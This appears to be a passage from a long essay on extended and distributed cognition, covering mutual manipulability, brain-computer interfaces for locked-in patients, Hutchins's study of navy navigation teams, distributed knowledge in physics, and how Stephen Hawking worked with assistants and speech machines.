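Nobody can now work out what either half does without considering the other, which is a reason to treat the two as one system. Palermos accepts that his condition excludes shopping lists and directory services, so he avoids Rupert's objection about the man with the telephone operator. But when applied to stored beliefs, the condition also seems to exclude the name of a childhood neighbour that a woman hasn't thought of for forty years. It also seems to include too much. Two tennis players in a rally continually respond to each other and may well form one system, but it would be strange to say that each is part of the other's mind.

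The remaining test comes from laboratory practice. To find out whether a brain region is involved in a task, neuroscientists stimulate or disable the region and see whether performance changes. They also have people do the task and see whether activity in the region changes. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver turned this practice into a criterion called mutual manipulability. Part of a system that carries out a process counts as a component of that process if some change to the part changes the process and some change to the process changes the part. Many ordinary causes fail the last condition. For example, coffee may speed up mental arithmetic, but doing arithmetic doesn't change the coffee.

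The heart is a harder case for mutual manipulability. Doing a demanding sum raises the heart rate, and stopping the heart ends the sum, but the heart does none of the arithmetic. A defender could reply that stopping the heart ends everything, so it reveals nothing about arithmetic in particular. The criterion also requires that the component already be part of the system, which is a more difficult problem because the two sides dispute exactly that about Otto's notebook. Without this requirement, the criterion seems to show only that two things affect each other. Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, more or less accepts this. He treats mutual manipulability as a case of continuous reciprocal causation, the two-way influence that Palermos relies on, and argues that causes of this kind can be genuine parts of thinking. Adams and Aizawa have little reason to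 agree, since they insist that being coupled to a cognitive process doesn't make something part of it.

### Questions to ask of any device or helper

None of these tests is decisive, but they direct attention to facts that one can check. The following questions cover them, along with the route by which a device connects to its user, which matters to Chalmers:

1. What does the device or helper contribute? Does it store, work out or choose anything, or does it only carry out what the person has already settled?
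2. Is it there whenever the person needs it, and have the two adapted to each other so that using it takes little attention?
3. Does the person rely on what it supplies without checking, and could they notice and reject a mistake?
4. Does it take part in many different tasks, together with the same other abilities?
5. Do it and the person keep affecting each other while the task is going on?
6. Does changing it change the person's thinking, and does changing the thinking change what it does?
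7. Does the person deal with it through the senses and muscles, or does it connect directly to the brain?

Question 1 asks what the thing contributes, and it comes first because something can fit a person closely without doing any thinking. A racing cyclist's bicycle is reliable, adapted to her and in constant two-way interaction with her, but this makes it a candidate for part of her body rather than her mind. Answering question 1 takes some idea of what thinking is, so the list still requires a mark of the cognitive (a criterion for what counts as thinking).

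A tool that does more of the work may be less closely integrated with its user. Heersmink compares several ways of doing a difficult sum. With pen and paper, the person does most of the computing and the paper holds the intermediate results. With an abacus, moving the beads is itself computation. With a pocket calculator, the person only types in the numbers, and the calculator does the rest. The calculator contributes more than the paper, but it runs without further input between the last key press and the answer, whereas the person and the paper affect each other at every step.

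### Does a direct connection to the brain matter?

Under the parity principle, whether a device sits inside the skull or on a desk makes no difference in itself. Chalmers still agrees, but he now believes that how a device connects to a person determines whether it is an interesting case of an extended mind.

His reason comes from one of Clark's examples. A woman called Diva loses the ability to do simple division after minor brain damage, and an external silicon circuit connected to her brain restores it. Clark thought that anyone who agreed that the circuit was part of her dividing had accepted the key principle of his 2008 book. The philosopher Katalin Farkas objected in 2012 that if accepting such a case is enough to accept the thesis, the thesis is too weak to be interesting. Chalmers agrees, because even critics of the thesis such as Adams, Aizawa and Rupert accept cases like Diva's.

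Limiting the thesis to existing technology would make its truth depend on the date. Ned Block jokes that it was false when Clark and Chalmers wrote the article in 1995 but has since become true, thanks to smartphones. Chalmers prefers to specify how the mind extends. On his revised definition, external things can partly constitute a person's cognitive processes and mental states "in virtue of the subject's interacting with these entities via perception and action". Otto reads his notebook and writes in it, and the Tetris player sees the shape and presses the button, but Diva doesn't perceive her circuit or act on it. Some might deny that Otto's dealings with his notebook are genuine perception and action, so Chalmers also gives a version that requires only "sensorimotor interaction".

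A BCI that bypassed both perception and action would be like Diva's circuit. If it took over some of a person's calculating or remembering, part of that person's thinking would happen in silicon, and few people on either side of the debate would object. But the device would be an addition to the brain's machinery, so its success would give us no reason to think that a notebook could do the same. The direct connection that makes such a device easier to accept as part of someone's thinking also makes it weaker evidence that external objects like notebooks can be part of it, which is the claim philosophers dispute.

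The same distinction supports what Chalmers considers by far the strongest objection to extended minds, which is that the mind consists of what happens between perception and action. This would put Otto's notebook outside his mind and Diva's circuit inside hers, even if the circuit sits on a table. Chalmers thinks the objection captures much of the intuitive resistance to the notebook example, but he does not find it conclusive, because the notebook entry explains Otto's behaviour much as an ordinary belief would. He is more willing to accept perception and action as a boundary for consciousness. He suggests that, to be conscious, information must be directly available for controlling thought and action. Information in a notebook has to arrive through the eyes, unlike information in a circuit wired into the brain.

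Few implants fit the definition neatly. A person who moves a cursor with a BCI perceives the result, but it is less clear whether sending the command counts as an action. In *Doing Things with Thoughts*, Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2018) observe that the actions BCIs make possible seem to differ in kind from ordinary ones. Someone who types by imagining hand movements is surely doing something, though no muscle moves.

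### The dispute over locked-in people

Philosophers have argued about real devices mostly in the journal *Neuroethics*, and mostly about people in the locked-in state, who are awake and aware but almost unable to move or speak. Fenton and Alpert (2008), in *Extending Our View on Using BCIs for Locked-in Syndrome*, contend that BCIs extend these people's minds beyond their bodies. They set out the general case for extended minds in four premises:

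1. Machines attached to or implanted in people could restore or enhance their cognitive abilities.
2. Once such a machine is functionally integrated, it is reasonable to regard it as part of what underlies the person's thinking.
3. Devices outside the body could play a similar role.
4. It is mere prejudice to accept the implants and reject the outside devices.

The conclusion is that functionally integrated outside devices can be part of someone's thinking too. The argument may work for notebooks, but it can't show that implants qualify, because that is one of its premises. The premises also don't establish that the BCIs available to locked-in people restore cognitive abilities.

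Fenton and Alpert say that they are using the theory as a "lens" and needn't endorse it in general. On this view, a BCI does more than let a person who was intact all along communicate again. They argue that people develop by interacting with their physical and social surroundings, so someone who regains the ability to act and get a response may come to want different things and understand the world differently. They also describe a man who in March 1998 received an implant, an earlier device than the electrode grid of 2004. At first he moved a cursor by imagining that he was moving his hand, but eventually he could move it without imagining the hand.

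His case is good evidence that a person can adapt to an implant, but people can regain contact with others without one. The French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby, who could move only his left eyelid, dictated a book by blinking as an interpreter read out the alphabet. Communicating again may have changed him, but that change alone would not make the interpreter part of his mind.

Hibbert's *LIS and BCIs* (2016) summarises the replies. Sven Walter argued in 2010 that BCIs are not cases of extended cognition because they enhance bodily capacities, not cognitive ones. He also thought that the theory of extended cognition can't be used merely as a useful perspective, because it makes a claim about what minds are. The evidence on locked-in people gives his first point some support. In a 2002 survey of 44 of them, which Fenton and Alpert cite, 86% reported a good level of attention and 18.6%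 reported memory problems. If most of them could think well before they had any device, a BCI that lets them communicate mainly restores a means of expression. The survey relied on self-reports, though, and a two-year study of one man found slow information processing and poor mental arithmetic after his stroke.

Walter recommended a different theory, enactive cognition, which holds that thinking is how a living system makes sense of the world through interacting with its surroundings. This seems to predict that people who can no longer act will lose some of their ability to think. In 2008 the BCI researchers Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer similarly suggested that BCIs might have failed completely locked-in people, who have no voluntary movement left, because their goal-directed thinking had been extinguished. That can't be true of everyone in this state, because in 2022 researchers reported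 that a completely locked-in man had used an implant to spell out sentences.

Miriam Kyselo answered Walter by pointing out that people who believe in extended cognition already count some bodily processes as cognitive, so showing that a BCI replaces a bodily capacity doesn't show that it plays no part in thinking. This seems right, but it matters which bodily process the BCI replaces. Counting on one's fingers is a good candidate for part of working out a sum, but pointing to the answer afterwards is not. Kyselo also thinks that extended cognition has no account of the self, and that the enactive view is a better guide to how a BCI might change who someone is.

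In *Embodied tools, cognitive tools and brain-computer interfaces* (2013), Heersmink separated BCIs that move devices such as robotic arms from those that control things on a screen and those that produce language, and concluded that none of them yet extended the body or the mind. A skilled user might stop noticing the electrodes, but not the whole system, and the system did not play a role characteristic of thinking. He suggested that better-designed spelling systems might extend cognition. He was judging the technology of 2013, and much has changed since. But van Balen, van Grunsven and colleagues observe in *What is It Like to Communicate While Locked-In?* (2026) that BCI research still focuses largely on speed and accuracy, and a faster system does not necessarily do any of the user's thinking.

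Another position is that a person's mind can extend further than the person. On this view, Otto's notebook might hold some of his beliefs without being part of him, because he has no sensation in it. A robotic arm that he could feel and move as his own would more plausibly be part of him, even if it stored no beliefs. The distinction seems useful because harming a person and destroying some of their stored beliefs may be different wrongs.

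Hibbert thinks the participants went wrong by looking for a single theory of all BCIs. She recommends judging each theory by how well it serves a particular research programme. A researcher studying calculation might treat a person with pencil and paper as one system, while a researcher studying one brain region could leave the pencil out. This is sensible advice for scientists, but it doesn't help much with questions such as whether a sentence expresses the user's own thinking, because two research programmes could divide the same conversation differently and both succeed.

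### Closeness to the brain

Clark's interest in brain implants goes back at least to *Re-Inventing Ourselves* (2007), which discusses the idea that new interfaces might literally extend a reasoning agent. Hardalupas and Buccella (2018) deny that BCIs, especially those that control movement, support the extended-mind thesis. They point out that BCI researchers seem to assume that a device works better the closer it is to the brain, and regard implants as more promising than scalp electrodes. This is hard to reconcile with the extended-mind thesis, which implies that closeness to the brain should make no difference.

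Researchers want devices near the brain to get a clearer signal. This is in tension with the extended mind thesis, but the conflict is probably not serious. The thesis is only that location doesn't matter in itself, so its defenders can accept that location affects how well a device works. If a scalp cap could read the same signals as an implant, Clark would have no reason to treat them differently, and presumably neither would the researchers.

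Clark expects the brain will eventually treat a well-integrated device as part of the body, without complex internal representations to translate between neural signals and movements. Hardalupas and Buccella reply that present devices still need such representations, and that this difference matters if one compares in detail how the processes work. Clark can respond, as he did to Rupert, that this comparison is too detailed. Hardalupas and Buccella also argue that all the evidence about BCIs and thinking shows only that one affects the other, which leaves open whether a device is part of the process. This argument is stronger, and it applies equally to Craver's criterion. But it also counts against the embedded view, since evidence of cause and effect can't show that a device is merely a cause.

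### A cursor implant and a memory implant

Suppose a paralysed man has an implant that lets him move a cursor to pick out letters. A woman with a damaged memory has an implant that stores what she learns and, when she tries to remember something, stimulates her brain to bring it to mind. Her device is imaginary, as the memory implants researchers have tested are much cruder.

The cursor implant contributes no content, because the man has already chosen the letter K and the decoder only works out where he is trying to move. The woman's implant stores an address and supplies it when she needs it, as memory does. Either device could be constantly available and well adapted to its user, but the man can see and correct a straying cursor, while the woman can't inspect what her implant stores. An address occurs to her, and she assumes she remembered it. By the standards Clark and Chalmers set for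 Otto, this automatic trust counts in favour of treating the implant as part of her mind. It also leaves her worse off than the parent with the shopping list if someone changes an entry.

Rupert's test gives a less clear result. The man may use the cursor for email, television and games, but usually only after he has decided what to do. The woman's implant would help with little except finding places if it stored only addresses, but if it stored whatever she learned, it would take part in nearly everything she did, along with the attention and language she had always used.

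The man's cursor meets the requirement of continuous feedback better than the woman's implant does. He sees where the cursor is going and adjusts his attempt, which changes the decoder's output, and he adjusts again. Her implant might supply an address once and then do nothing, much like a shopping list. Yet her implant is surely the better candidate for part of someone's thinking, which is a reason to doubt that feedback is necessary.

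The result of the mutual manipulability test depends on which process is being considered. When the process is moving the cursor, changing the decoder changes the movement, and trying to move differently changes what the decoder does. When it is deciding what to write, however, switching the implant off may leave the decision intact. In the woman's case, the process is remembering. Erasing an entry prevents her from recalling the address, and trying to recall it activates the implant.

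Her implant also bypasses perception and action. Adams, Aizawa and Rupert could therefore agree that some of her remembering takes place in the implant, while still denying that any of Otto's takes place in his notebook. It is reasonable to call her implant part of her memory, as an addition to the brain's machinery. The man uses his implant only to pick out letters he has already chosen, so it extends what he can do but not what he thinks with.

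He could also use the implant to play Tetris, turning a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. The electrodes and decoder are the same, but turning the shape is now a step in working out the answer. There is therefore as much reason to count the implant as part of his thinking as there is to count the button as part of an ordinary player's.

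## Field studies of thinking spread over people and instruments

The best-known field study of distributed cognition is about the team needed to bring a large ship into harbour. In the summer of 1984 the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, then a civilian scientist working for the US Navy, began working from the navigation bridge of a Navy ship to study how individuals think in everyday work. Hutchins (1995) recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* that he realised only after his first period at sea how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over a group.

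He recorded and transcribed the crew's talk, giving the ship and the sailors false names. He treated the whole navigation team, including its charts and instruments, as a "cognitive and computational system". He used "computation" to mean creating representations, changing their form and passing them on. These representations could be marks in a logbook or events in a brain, so he could follow a piece of information from person to instrument to person. The anthropologist Hélène Mialet later took a broadly similar approach to studying Stephen Hawking's work.

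### One position fix

Close to land, the crew had to plot the ship's position about every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, put the team at up to ten people. A single fix goes roughly like this:

1. The plotter, who works at the chart on the bridge, chooses landmarks that the chart shows and has the bearing takers told which ones to use.
2. At a signal, two bearing takers on opposite sides of the ship aim telescopic sights, called alidades, at the landmarks. Each reads off a bearing, which is the landmark's direction in degrees.
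3. They report the bearings over a telephone circuit to a recorder on the bridge.
4. The recorder writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud.
5. The plotter sets each number on a hoey, a tool like a ruler joined to a protractor, and uses it to draw a line through the landmark on the chart.
6. The ship is where the lines meet.

The geometry is simple. Let x and y be the ship's unknown distances east and north of some point on the chart. If a landmark lies at (a, b) and its bearing, clockwise from north, is θ, then

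(a − x) cos θ = (b − y) sin θ

One bearing places the ship somewhere on a line, and a second normally fixes its position. The chart and hoey are designed so that the plotter can find this position by drawing the lines, without anyone on the bridge solving equations.

Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* quotes Hutchins, who wrote in 1990 that each step in computing the ship's position is "a trivial task for the person who performs it". Done in the right order, the steps produce the position. The plotter is the first to know the result but works from directions that other people measured, so no one on the team computes the position from beginning to end.

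### What the observations explain

Describing the team this way explains some of its abilities better than describing each sailor. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams on several ships and found that the teams made surprisingly many mistakes but caught virtually all of them themselves. One reason they catch mistakes is that navigators take three bearings when two would be enough. The three lines form a small triangle on the chart, and a bad bearing makes the triangle larger.

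Another reason is the order in which sailors learn the jobs. Novices start by gathering readings and later move on to processing them, which is also the order in which information moves through the system. A plotter who notices a bad bearing has usually taken bearings and can guess what went wrong. Nobody seems to have designed the system with this in mind.

The division of labour also hides some errors. The plotter has to treat a bearing as a direction, but a bearing taker can treat it as just three digits and may report a number that cannot be right. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing bearing takers the full 360-degree circle, instead of the small part of the scale they normally see, to remind them what the number means. An investigator who tested only the sailors' eyesight and arithmetic would be unlikely to think of this remedy.

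Hutchins also ran computer simulations of groups that exchange information, and found that more communication did not always improve the result. He claims more generally that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from their members' properties alone. If this means only that organisation affects how well a group solves problems, the navigation studies support it well.

### Does the team have a mind?

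According to Blomberg, Hutchins credits the navigation team as a whole with perceiving, remembering and even confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. He denies that this is a metaphor. In his view, engineers modelled the computer on social systems like the navigation team, and psychologists then modelled the human mind on the computer. On this account, the language of computation applied to groups before individual minds.

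Even if this history is right, it supports only the claim that teams compute. Adams and Aizawa accept that claim but hold that only the part of the computing that takes place in people's brains is thinking. Rupert argues that a group mind would need mental representations of its own, whereas the figures in the log, like the entries in Otto's notebook, get their meaning from the people who use them.

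Hutchins compares the Navy team with traditional navigators in Micronesia, who cross open sea without charts or instruments by watching the stars and picturing how islands move past the canoe. He argues that both solve the same problem when it is described abstractly enough. This is not enough to show that if the Micronesian navigator is thinking, so is the team, although the parity principle might imply that it is. A satellite receiver also works out where a ship is, and few people would say that it thinks.

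Blomberg finds a further difficulty in Hutchins's own criterion, which places the edge of a cognitive system where interaction between parts becomes much less dense. The bearing takers and the bridge exchange little more than landmark names and some numbers by telephone. By this standard, the plotter, recorder and chart look more like a single system than the whole team does. Blomberg suggests that the case for a group agent might be stronger if the group worked with representations that no member understood as such. The fix cycle offers no clear example, since some sailor reads each number and line.

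The study also does not show that any sailor's mind has grown. A bearing taker lines up a hairline with a landmark and reads a scale, and Hutchins counts the scale and hairline as part of the system at that moment. But an embedded theorist would expect the same behaviour from someone using an aid. If anything, the observations suggest that each sailor has less to think about than one might expect. A bearing taker doesn't need to know where the ship is, and even the navigator who supervises the team works mainly from the chart and logs.

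### Who knows the result of an experiment?

Researchers have applied the same ideas to science, where it matters more who has the knowledge because knowledge is the product. In high-energy physics, large collaborations build detectors several storeys high to record particle collisions. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina studied how these physicists work, and in *How Superorganisms Change* she describes "the erasure of the individual epistemic subject", meaning that the single scientist is no longer the one who knows. The physicists use the word "experiment" for the detector and the collaboration together. Members speak for the experiment, whereas scientists in many other fields speak for their own work. They coordinate mostly without a chain of command, because they schedule their work around the detector's needs and trust one another. She compares this arrangement to a colony of social insects.

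She observes that physicists can leave the experiment, a large difference from insects. A honeybee cannot survive alone, but a physicist can take a job elsewhere and presumably still know what the experiment found. Her evidence shows how physicists share work and credit, but not that the experiment itself believes or understands anything. If "knowing" requires belief, one can accept everything she observed and still say that only the physicists know.

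The philosopher Ronald Giere takes roughly this position. In *The Role of Computation in Scientific Cognition*, he imagines a hundred people running the ATLAS detector at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to get data on the mass of the Higgs boson. No number of people could get the data without the machines, so he says the ability to get them belongs to the whole system. But he doesn't think this means the system knows the mass. A physicist can calculate how far a falling ball is from the ground, but the ball doesn't know the distance. By the same reasoning, the detector by itself doesn't know what it has detected.

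Giere considers three answers to the question "Who knows?" One is that the experiment itself knows, as Knorr-Cetina holds, and another is that only the people do. The third is to say "this experiment has shown that" and name no knower. He finds this last form useful because scientific knowledge is public. A result becomes part of science only when its discoverers publish it, though each of them may know it personally before then. In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, Giere (2003) allows for "simple collective knowledge" but sees no need for a distributed mind or consciousness, and he takes the agency in such a system to be ordinary human agency.

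Giere (2008) treats responsibility similarly in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, denying that an object is morally responsible for an outcome just because the outcome could not have happened without it. This seems right, since otherwise every necessary cause of an accident, including the road, would share the blame for it.

### Vaesen's objection

The philosopher Krist Vaesen thinks Giere cannot have it both ways. In *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, Vaesen argues that if only people can know things, Giere's distributed system turns back into an individual thinker with some equipment. His example, which he takes from Giere, is the Hubble Space Telescope. Suppose that the system's overall job is to produce knowledge, and that it does so in four steps:

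capture data → send them to Earth → put them in readable form → turn them into knowledge

Vaesen says that in a real system no single part does the job of the whole. For example, no part of a watch keeps time by itself. But if only a scientist can turn data into knowledge, the scientist already does what the whole system was supposed to do. It would be more natural to describe two systems, a telescope that produces data and a scientist who produces knowledge from them, which is the traditional picture Giere wanted to replace.

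The argument is not quite as strong as it looks, because the scientist does not do the whole job. The last step starts from images, whereas the whole process starts from light from a distant galaxy. Giere can say that the telescope does part of the work of producing knowledge without having any knowledge. But Vaesen also argues, more modestly, that we should keep the traditional description, with two systems, if it explains everything that the description with one system explains. He adds that anyone who prefers distributed cognition should show what more it explains.

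The research on errors in navigation comes close to meeting this demand. It is harder to meet in science, partly because scientific work is less regular. The navigation team repeats a single well-defined task, but Brown, in *Science as socially distributed cognition*, doubts that most scientific activities have a task that can be specified so precisely. Laboratories also change their instruments and methods, so it may be unclear from one month to the next what belongs to the system.

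Vaesen's picture, in which a scientist receives the data and produces the knowledge, has its own problem with high-energy physics. Giere, following Knorr-Cetina, points out that no single person in that field interprets the final output. Some of the physicists understand the hardware, others the software or the theory. Vaesen allows that the second system might then be a group of scientists, but that again raises the question of whether the group knows anything its members don't.

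A person can know a result without being able to defend all of it. A physicist who has good reason to trust the detector and her colleagues can know what the experiment found, even if she could not check the software herself. The reasons for believing the result are then spread over many people, each of whom may know it. Knowledge can be distributed in this fairly modest sense without the experiment having a mind.

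### Work, knowledge and responsibility

Doing the work, knowing the result and answering for it can therefore fall to different people. This is already true on the ship, where the whole team produces the fix, the plotter knows it first, and the officer directing the ship is responsible for its course.

Brown describes a biomedical engineering laboratory that Nancy Nersessian and her colleagues studied, where researchers use a device called a bioreactor to imitate the flow of blood over arterial cells. Suppose that in such a laboratory an engineer calibrates the bioreactor, a biologist grows the cells, and a doctoral student runs the experiment and finds that faster flow changes the cells' shape. The work is spread over three people and a machine. At first only the student knows the result, but the student must rely on the engineer to vouch for the calibration and on the biologist to vouch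 for the health of the cells. The grounds for the claim are therefore distributed even while only one person knows it.

Suppose the result is wrong because the engineer skipped a calibration and recorded it as done. The engineer, who may never have heard of the result, is to blame, and the biologist is not, despite having done as much of the work. If the calibration was sound and a pump later failed in a way nobody could have detected, the pump caused the error but nobody is to blame. In either case, the head of the laboratory might have to correct the published paper, even if they did none of the work.

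## How Stephen Hawking worked with assistants, students and machines

Stephen Hawking could not have stepped in for most of the people who worked around him, unlike the plotter on a Navy ship, who has usually taken bearings before and could fill in for a sick bearing taker. Hawking could not write down an equation for more than forty years, and he could not speak for the last thirty-two years of his life. He lost these abilities one at a time, so we can trace who or what took over each of them.

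### Writing, then speech

In early 1963, soon after Hawking's 21st birthday, doctors told him he had an incurable disease, later identified as ALS, and probably had two years to live. For some years he managed with informal help. In *A Few Recollections of Stephen*, the physicist James Hartle (2018) remembers when Hawking could still speak and walk a little with assistance, and needed help only from the people around him.

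Hawking's handwriting failed first, and Dean and Gordon (2024), archivists at Cambridge University Library, trace its decline through his papers there in *Collaboration and mediation*. In 1965 his fiancée, Jane Wilde, wrote out his application for a college fellowship. After they married, she typed his thesis, which he wrote illegibly during the week and dictated to her at weekends. The last long manuscript in his hand is a 1972 lecture on event horizons, the boundaries beyond which events cannot affect an observer. He wrote 187 pages, and Jane and other helpers wrote the rest. Kip Thorne, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), says that Hawking completely lost the ability to write equations by hand while visiting there in 1974–75.

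By the late 1970s only a few relatives and colleagues could understand Hawking's speech, according to *Stephen William Hawking CH CBE* (Carr, Ellis and colleagues, 2018), a memoir by physicists who had worked with him. Colleagues sometimes gave his lectures for him, or he spoke and one of them repeated his words to the audience. In the summer of 1985 he caught pneumonia while visiting CERN. Surgeons performed a tracheotomy, an opening in the windpipe, to save his life, and he lost what speech he had left.

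He had been trying out machines for more than ten years by then. In 1973 he wrote to a company that made special controls for electric typewriters, and in 1975 he described to a correspondent a typewriter he worked with two levers. By 1980 he could write on the university's computer with two joysticks and a foot switch, but he preferred to dictate to his secretary, which was faster as long as the secretary could understand him.

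### The people around him

At first, students did much of what paid staff did later. From 1974 until the mid-1980s, one or more of Hawking's students or junior colleagues helped him at home and with research, and one of them, Don Page, lived with the family. Nurses gradually took over his care, and students then worked with him mainly on physics. Hawking first had a secretary at Caltech, then at least eleven personal assistants in Cambridge between 1975 and 2018. In about 1983, his department added a graduate assistant, who helped with travel and lectures and increasingly specialised in his communication equipment.

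The most detailed account of this arrangement comes from Mialet, who spent about ten years observing and interviewing Hawking and the people around him. She describes the division of labour roughly as follows:

- The personal assistant dealt with the media, travel, email and requests from the public.
- The graduate assistant looked after the machines, made phone calls, booked plane tickets, prepared images and diagrams, and handled journalists on trips.
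- Students drew diagrams, did calculations and solved equations, and they also wrote up and extended Hawking's ideas.
- Nurses took care of his physical needs.
- The computer gave him words with which to write articles and talks and answer questions.
- The synthesizer spoke the words.

Mialet was surprised by how little Hawking could do himself, and she concludes that his thinking depended on this whole network. But some jobs on her list are much closer to physics than others. A student who extended an idea presumably affected what the paper said, while a different assistant could have booked the same flight without affecting a paper at all.

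Assistants also had to interpret him. Dean and Gordon reproduce an entry from a graduate assistant's notebook of April 2009, about which computer files to keep for an archive. Hawking's first instruction is "My documents", and words in brackets complete it to say that those files should go on the master copy. It isn't clear whether the assistant or the archivists supplied the brackets, but the assistant must have understood the fragment in a similar way to act on it. Other instructions were complete, such as "Don't destroy anything yet" and "Leave emails alone." The archivists warn against treating these notes as Hawking's settled wishes.

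The letters from his office are a similar mixture. Earlier in his career they were usually in the first person, even when an assistant had typed them. By the early 1990s his personal assistant was writing about popular books and films on his behalf and referring to him in the third person, while the few surviving academic letters stayed in the first person. Dean and Gordon can't tell whether this was the assistant's habit, a result of the growing number of letters, or Hawking's decision.

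### From a twitch to a spoken sentence

After the operation, Hawking at first picked out letters on a spelling card by raising his eyebrows, according to Bell's *Stephen Hawking's Eternal Voice*. In late 1985 he received a speech synthesizer and Equalizer, a program for choosing words on a screen that Walt Woltosz of the company Words Plus had written for his disabled mother-in-law. With these Hawking could write 10 to 15 words a minute, according to *History of Professor Hawking's voice synthesizer* by Jonathan Wood, one of his graduate assistants. David Mason, an engineer married to one of the nurses, fitted the equipment to the wheelchair.

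Engineers replaced many of the parts over the years, but the procedure changed little. By about 2012 it went like this:

1. A cursor moves by itself across the letters and words on a screen in front of Hawking.
2. When it reaches the one he wants, he twitches his cheek. An infrared sensor on his glasses detects the change in light, and the cursor stops there.
3. The software suggests words that fit what he has typed so far. He selects one in the same way or goes on spelling.
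4. He saves the finished text or sends it to the synthesizer, which reads it aloud.

He had earlier used a hand switch, until his thumb became too weak. Dean and Gordon date the cheek sensor to 2008, but Scientific American's *Chipmaker Races to Save Stephen Hawking’s Speech as His Condition Deteriorates*, published in January 2013, says he had used his cheek for the past decade.

In 1981 Hawking asked the maker of his home computer about using two four-position joysticks to choose from 256 letters and common words. Moving both sticks gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so two such moves can select any of 16 × 16 = 256 items. The cheek switch he used later conveyed far less information at a time, because he could only twitch or not twitch and had to wait for the cursor to reach each item.

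By the time of the 2013 article, Hawking was down to about one word a minute. At that speed, a 5,000-word lecture would take more than 80 hours. It is unclear when he became this slow. In Intel Free Press' *Interview With Stephen Hawking's Computer Builder*, the engineer Travis Bonifield recalls that Hawking managed one word a minute when they first met, apparently in 2001, but also calls him "pretty snappy" at the time. In late 2011, Hawking wrote to Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, saying that his input had become very slow and asking whether the company could help.

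Audiences at his lectures heard little of this delay, because he wrote the text in advance and sent it to the synthesizer a sentence at a time. As early as 1988 he could save up to half an hour of speech in one file. Some of the scripts contain deliberate misspellings that made the synthesizer pronounce words correctly. The 1988 system also let him write equations by selecting words that the formatting program TeX turned into symbols, so he could put mathematics on paper without a student, though slowly.

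In December 2014, after three years of work with Hawking, Intel (2014) presented a new system for him. The company reported that he could type twice as fast and carry out common tasks, such as browsing or switching between documents, ten times faster. He now had to type less than 20% of all characters, because a word predictor from SwiftKey supplied the rest. The predictor learned from his use, so its suggestions increasingly reflected his vocabulary. Much of the other improvement came from shortcuts. IT Pro's *Stephen Hawking's communication tech bags Intel upgrade* reports that opening a file took ten seconds with the new system, compared with up to three minutes when he had to steer a mouse pointer with his cheek.

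These are Intel's own figures, and it gave no starting speed. If Hawking was still writing one word a minute, he could now write two, well below the five to ten that Intel's chief technology officer had hoped for. The 20% figure measures how much he typed, not how much of the wording he chose. If he types "th" and selects "thermodynamics" from a list, he has typed two of the fourteen letters but chosen the whole word. When the software suggests a whole next word before he has typed any of it, his choice is harder to judge, since he might accept a word that is good enough to save himself several minutes. Intel's figure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

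Hawking could refuse improvements and often did. In 1988 the synthesizer's manufacturer gave him a newer card, but he disliked its voice and had the company put the 1986 version back. The older voice came from the speech researcher Dennis Klatt's recordings of himself. Hawking said in 2006 that he kept it because he hadn't heard one he liked better and "because I have identified with it", as Bell reports. By then the hardware was wearing out. Intel engineers wrote a software imitation for a notebook computer that he could use on flights and whenever he was out of his wheelchair, according to Arizona State University's *Giving voice to genius*. In January 2018, two months before he died, he approved a software copy of the original.

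### The test with brain signals

Hawking operated his communication system with a muscle, so it was not a BCI. One company, NeuroVigil, tried recording his brain activity. *Experimental device translates brain waves into speech* (Physics Today, June 2012) reported that its founder, Philip Low, was working with Hawking on a prototype headband called iBrain. The report says that Hawking was still using his cheek sensor, although the headline suggests a working speech device.

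The only result reported in the press comes from Low himself. When Hawking imagined squeezing his right hand into a ball, Low saw a change in the recorded signal, according to International Business Times' *iBrain*, which quotes The New York Times. Low hoped a computer could eventually translate a repeatable pattern into a letter, word or command. Detecting a change is only a first step towards that, and neither report describes Hawking communicating anything with the headband.

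Intel's engineers later left brain recording out of their design. Scientific American's *Intel Upgrades Stephen Hawking's Portal to the World* quotes the project's leader, Lama Nachman, as saying that Hawking didn't want a new system, which ruled out scalp electrodes and new eye-tracking methods. His case is therefore evidence about help from people and ordinary computers, not direct evidence about implants.

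### Doing the physics

Hawking said in 1983 that he concentrated on problems he could interpret geometrically. He often worked with someone else, which was "a great help, because they can do all the equations" (quoted in Dean and Gordon). Many of these problems involved Penrose diagrams, which fit an entire spacetime, including points infinitely far away, onto a page by distorting sizes while preserving angles. They show, for example, which events could ever send a signal to a distant observer. Mialet found that students did the pages of calculation that went with the diagrams.

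Thorne thinks Hawking developed this way of working because of his disease. In the memoir by Carr and colleagues, Thorne says that Hawking developed an "amazing ability" to visualise and manipulate geometrical relationships in his head as he lost the use of his hands. Much of Hawking's breakthrough research relied on this ability, and Thorne suggests that it may have given him insights he would never otherwise have had.

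Thorne knew Hawking's work well, but nobody can know how Hawking would have worked with healthy hands. Hawking also had some of these habits as a doctoral student. He told the audience at the astronomer Fred Hoyle's Royal Society talk that Hoyle's calculations were wrong, which he had worked out in his head. His thesis applied Penrose's geometrical methods to the universe as a whole. The disease may have strengthened an ability and a preference he already had.

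The astronomer Martin Rees, who worked in the same building, describes what seems to have been the period just before Hawking's most famous result. Rees would push the wheelchair into the office and, at Hawking's request, open a difficult book on quantum theory. Hawking then sat "hunched motionless for hours" and could not turn the pages without help. Rees wondered whether his powers were failing. Within a year, however, Hawking had found that black holes give off radiation as if they were warm. He submitted the result to *Nature* in January 1974. The temperature T of a black hole of mass M is

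T = ħc³ / (8πGkM)

Everything on the right except M is a constant of nature, so a heavier black hole is colder. The formula takes only a few seconds to dictate, but its derivation is long and technical.

Rees could see that Hawking needed someone to handle the book, but he couldn't see what Hawking was thinking. Rees links those hours to the discovery because it came soon afterwards. His account is still useful because for much of that time nobody was calculating for Hawking or writing down what he said.

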